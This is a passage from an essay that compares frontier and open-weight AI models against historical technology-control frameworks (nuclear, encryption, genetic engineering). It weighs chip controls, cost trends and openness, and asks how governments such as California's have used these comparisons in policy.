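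**Barriers.** Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading developers have since spent far more on each generation. But the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $1 million in four years. DeepSeek claimed that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 cost under $6 million, which made the barrier look lower still, though the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

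Vermeer's table covers barriers to competing in a technology's development, while his nuclear scenario describes AI that requires substantial resources "to acquire and use". The two differed little for nuclear weapons, since a country that wanted a bomb generally had to build one. The difference matters for AI because a frontier model is enormously expensive to develop, but anyone can use it for the price of a subscription. Under the second wording, AI's rating would be "no", and developers would have to limit access through their control over customers' accounts, as cost does for nuclear weapons.

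**Physical assets.** Belfield found that advanced chips depend on few suppliers, and Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict sales to China of advanced chips or chipmaking machines. That supports a "yes" rating for training and running a frontier model. The restrictions also encourage China to build its own supply, so the rating could change within a few years.

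### What Vermeer's framework recommends

The frontier model has the same four ratings as nuclear technology. The open-weight model has the same four as encryption.

Vermeer's scenarios therefore suggest an agency like the IAEA for frontier models. Hatz reviews a more drastic proposal, in which Emery-Xu and colleagues would apply to AI the international control that American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that the arrangement has no modern precedent.

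But Vermeer also requires that the parties agree on the danger, a condition that isn't in his table. The UN panel's shared warning suggests that experts have moved closer to agreement. Governments are much further apart, as the American vote against the panel's members and the thin results of the Global Dialogue showed. So although a frontier model resembles nuclear technology in every row of Vermeer's table, an inspectorate is out of reach for now.

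For the open-weight model, Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any mechanism that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He would rely instead on shared norms, as in genetic engineering. Developers would have to agree on which capabilities to test for before they publish a model, and on what to do if they find them. Such norms have some chance of working before release, when a few companies make the decision, but afterwards there are too many users to persuade.

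Small changes in the ratings alter these matches:

- If chips stopped being a useful point of control, the frontier model would have yes, yes, yes and no. Nuclear technology and encryption would then match it equally well, with three ratings each.
- The largest open-weight models need hardware that few homes have, so many people run them on rented servers. If a government could control those servers, the open model would have yes, yes, no and yes. Nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering would each match on three.
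- If Allen and Chan are right that biotechnology is dual-use, genetic engineering would match that last model exactly.

The footnote about Asilomar matters because it bears on the genetic engineering column. If one entry there changes, Vermeer's recommendation for cheap, dangerous AI follows from his table, at least for models too large to run at home. For models that run on a laptop, encryption is still the closest match.

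### The two models are a few months apart

Vermeer says his lessons apply to categories of AI only if AI research and development can be separated into those categories. That separation is difficult to maintain because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months. A closed model that fits the nuclear precedent in January may have an open equivalent that fits the encryption precedent by the end of the year.

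If inspectors found in January that a new frontier model gave real help with making a pathogen, and an open model caught up in September, controls on the first model would provide eight months to prepare. That time could help a great deal if laboratories used it to screen orders for dangerous DNA and governments stockpiled treatments, but very little if everyone treated the problem as solved. Ho and colleagues suggest that their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative could also provide time to prepare, because its access to strong models would give experts a head start in studying threats from other systems. They think this would help most if falling costs spread the ability to train dangerous models.

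Chip controls have a timing problem too. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments might explore controlling AI's inputs once many people can afford to build harmful systems. By then, though, chip controls would have to cover far more buyers, each needing fewer chips. They are easiest to run while a few companies buy nearly all the chips for frontier training, so a government that waits until it needs them will probably find them much less useful.

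### What Allen and Chan's framework recommends

On Allen and Chan's five dimensions, the same two models look like this:

| | Frontier model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model | What informed people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | High, after a delay | How soon, and whether defenders can keep up |
| Cost | High to build, low to use | Low | How fast training costs will fall |
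| Complexity | High to build, low to use | Low to use, moderate to adapt | How much skill a serious attack still takes |
| Civil and military overlap | High | High | Very little |
| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | Moderate | High | Whether inspectors could tell what a data centre is training |

An open-weight model already comes close to Allen and Chan's worst case, and how close depends mostly on the first row. The frontier model does not, because a state can still find its data centres and only a few companies can pay for them. If its weights were stolen, it would immediately belong in the open-weight column.

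Allen and Chan offer no rule for turning a profile into a policy, so getting advice from their framework takes more judgement than getting it from Vermeer's. For the frontier model, their three goals suggest supporting the industry, funding safety organisations with real authority, and protecting model weights as a military secret.

The closest lesson for open-weight models is the one about restraint drawn from biological weapons. It is hard to apply because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If American developers stopped releasing theirs, users would download the Chinese ones. A country that is behind may also gain from publishing, since free models reduce what the leader can charge. Restraint would therefore need Chinese agreement, perhaps limited to a few capabilities that neither government wants strangers to have, such as help with pathogens.

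The two frameworks differ most over leadership, the first of Allen and Chan's goals. Vermeer suspects that sole ownership of frontier AI would prove as unrealistic as a lasting nuclear monopoly. History supports him on monopoly, but a lead is different from a monopoly. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which might be a reason to want a wide lead. But Boudreaux and colleagues' reading of the Baruch Plan implies that a wide lead could also make a treaty harder to sign. Neither set of ratings shows which effect would be larger.

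### Have governments used any of this?

Governments have asked for such comparisons, including Allen and Chan's and the one by Black and colleagues. Jason Matheny, who requested Allen and Chan's 2017 study, has led RAND since 2022, and RAND published Vermeer's comparison. Greg Allen later directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. None of this proves that anyone chose a policy because of a table of ratings.

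California is the best example of historical comparison being used close to lawmaking. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They call historical case comparisons critical tools for evidence-based policy. Their cases include oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. They add that they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

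That September, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. These measures fit the lesson from tobacco well, because outsiders could not judge cigarettes fairly while the companies kept their research to themselves. But the bill Newsom vetoed had already contained versions of all three, so the historical cases probably helped to justify the measures more than they inspired them.

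National officials have more often used a single analogy. Hatz mentions the 2024 proposal, from a commission that advises Congress on China, for a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and the order compared the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The comparison conveys speed and government money, but it doesn't help anyone decide who should inspect the results, which is the sort of question the frameworks were meant to answer.

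Regulators also use analogies without saying so. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this an "analogy trap". If officials see AI as a tool, they apply product liability. If they see it as infrastructure, they write safety rules, and if they see it as an intermediary between people, they govern it as a platform. The paper argues that these partial analogies have scattered AI policy across data protection, consumer law, competition and national security, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. Some of that scatter surely comes from AI having many uses, since a single office could not sensibly regulate both chatbot privacy and missile guidance.

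A regulator using one of these frameworks could start with Vermeer's advice to keep monitoring how AI develops. Every year, it could rate the best closed model and the best open model on the same dimensions and publish its reasons. Two teams could rate the models separately to see where they disagree. The ratings for cost and chips are likely to change first, and a change in either would be a warning that a policy borrowed from the nuclear case was about to stop working.
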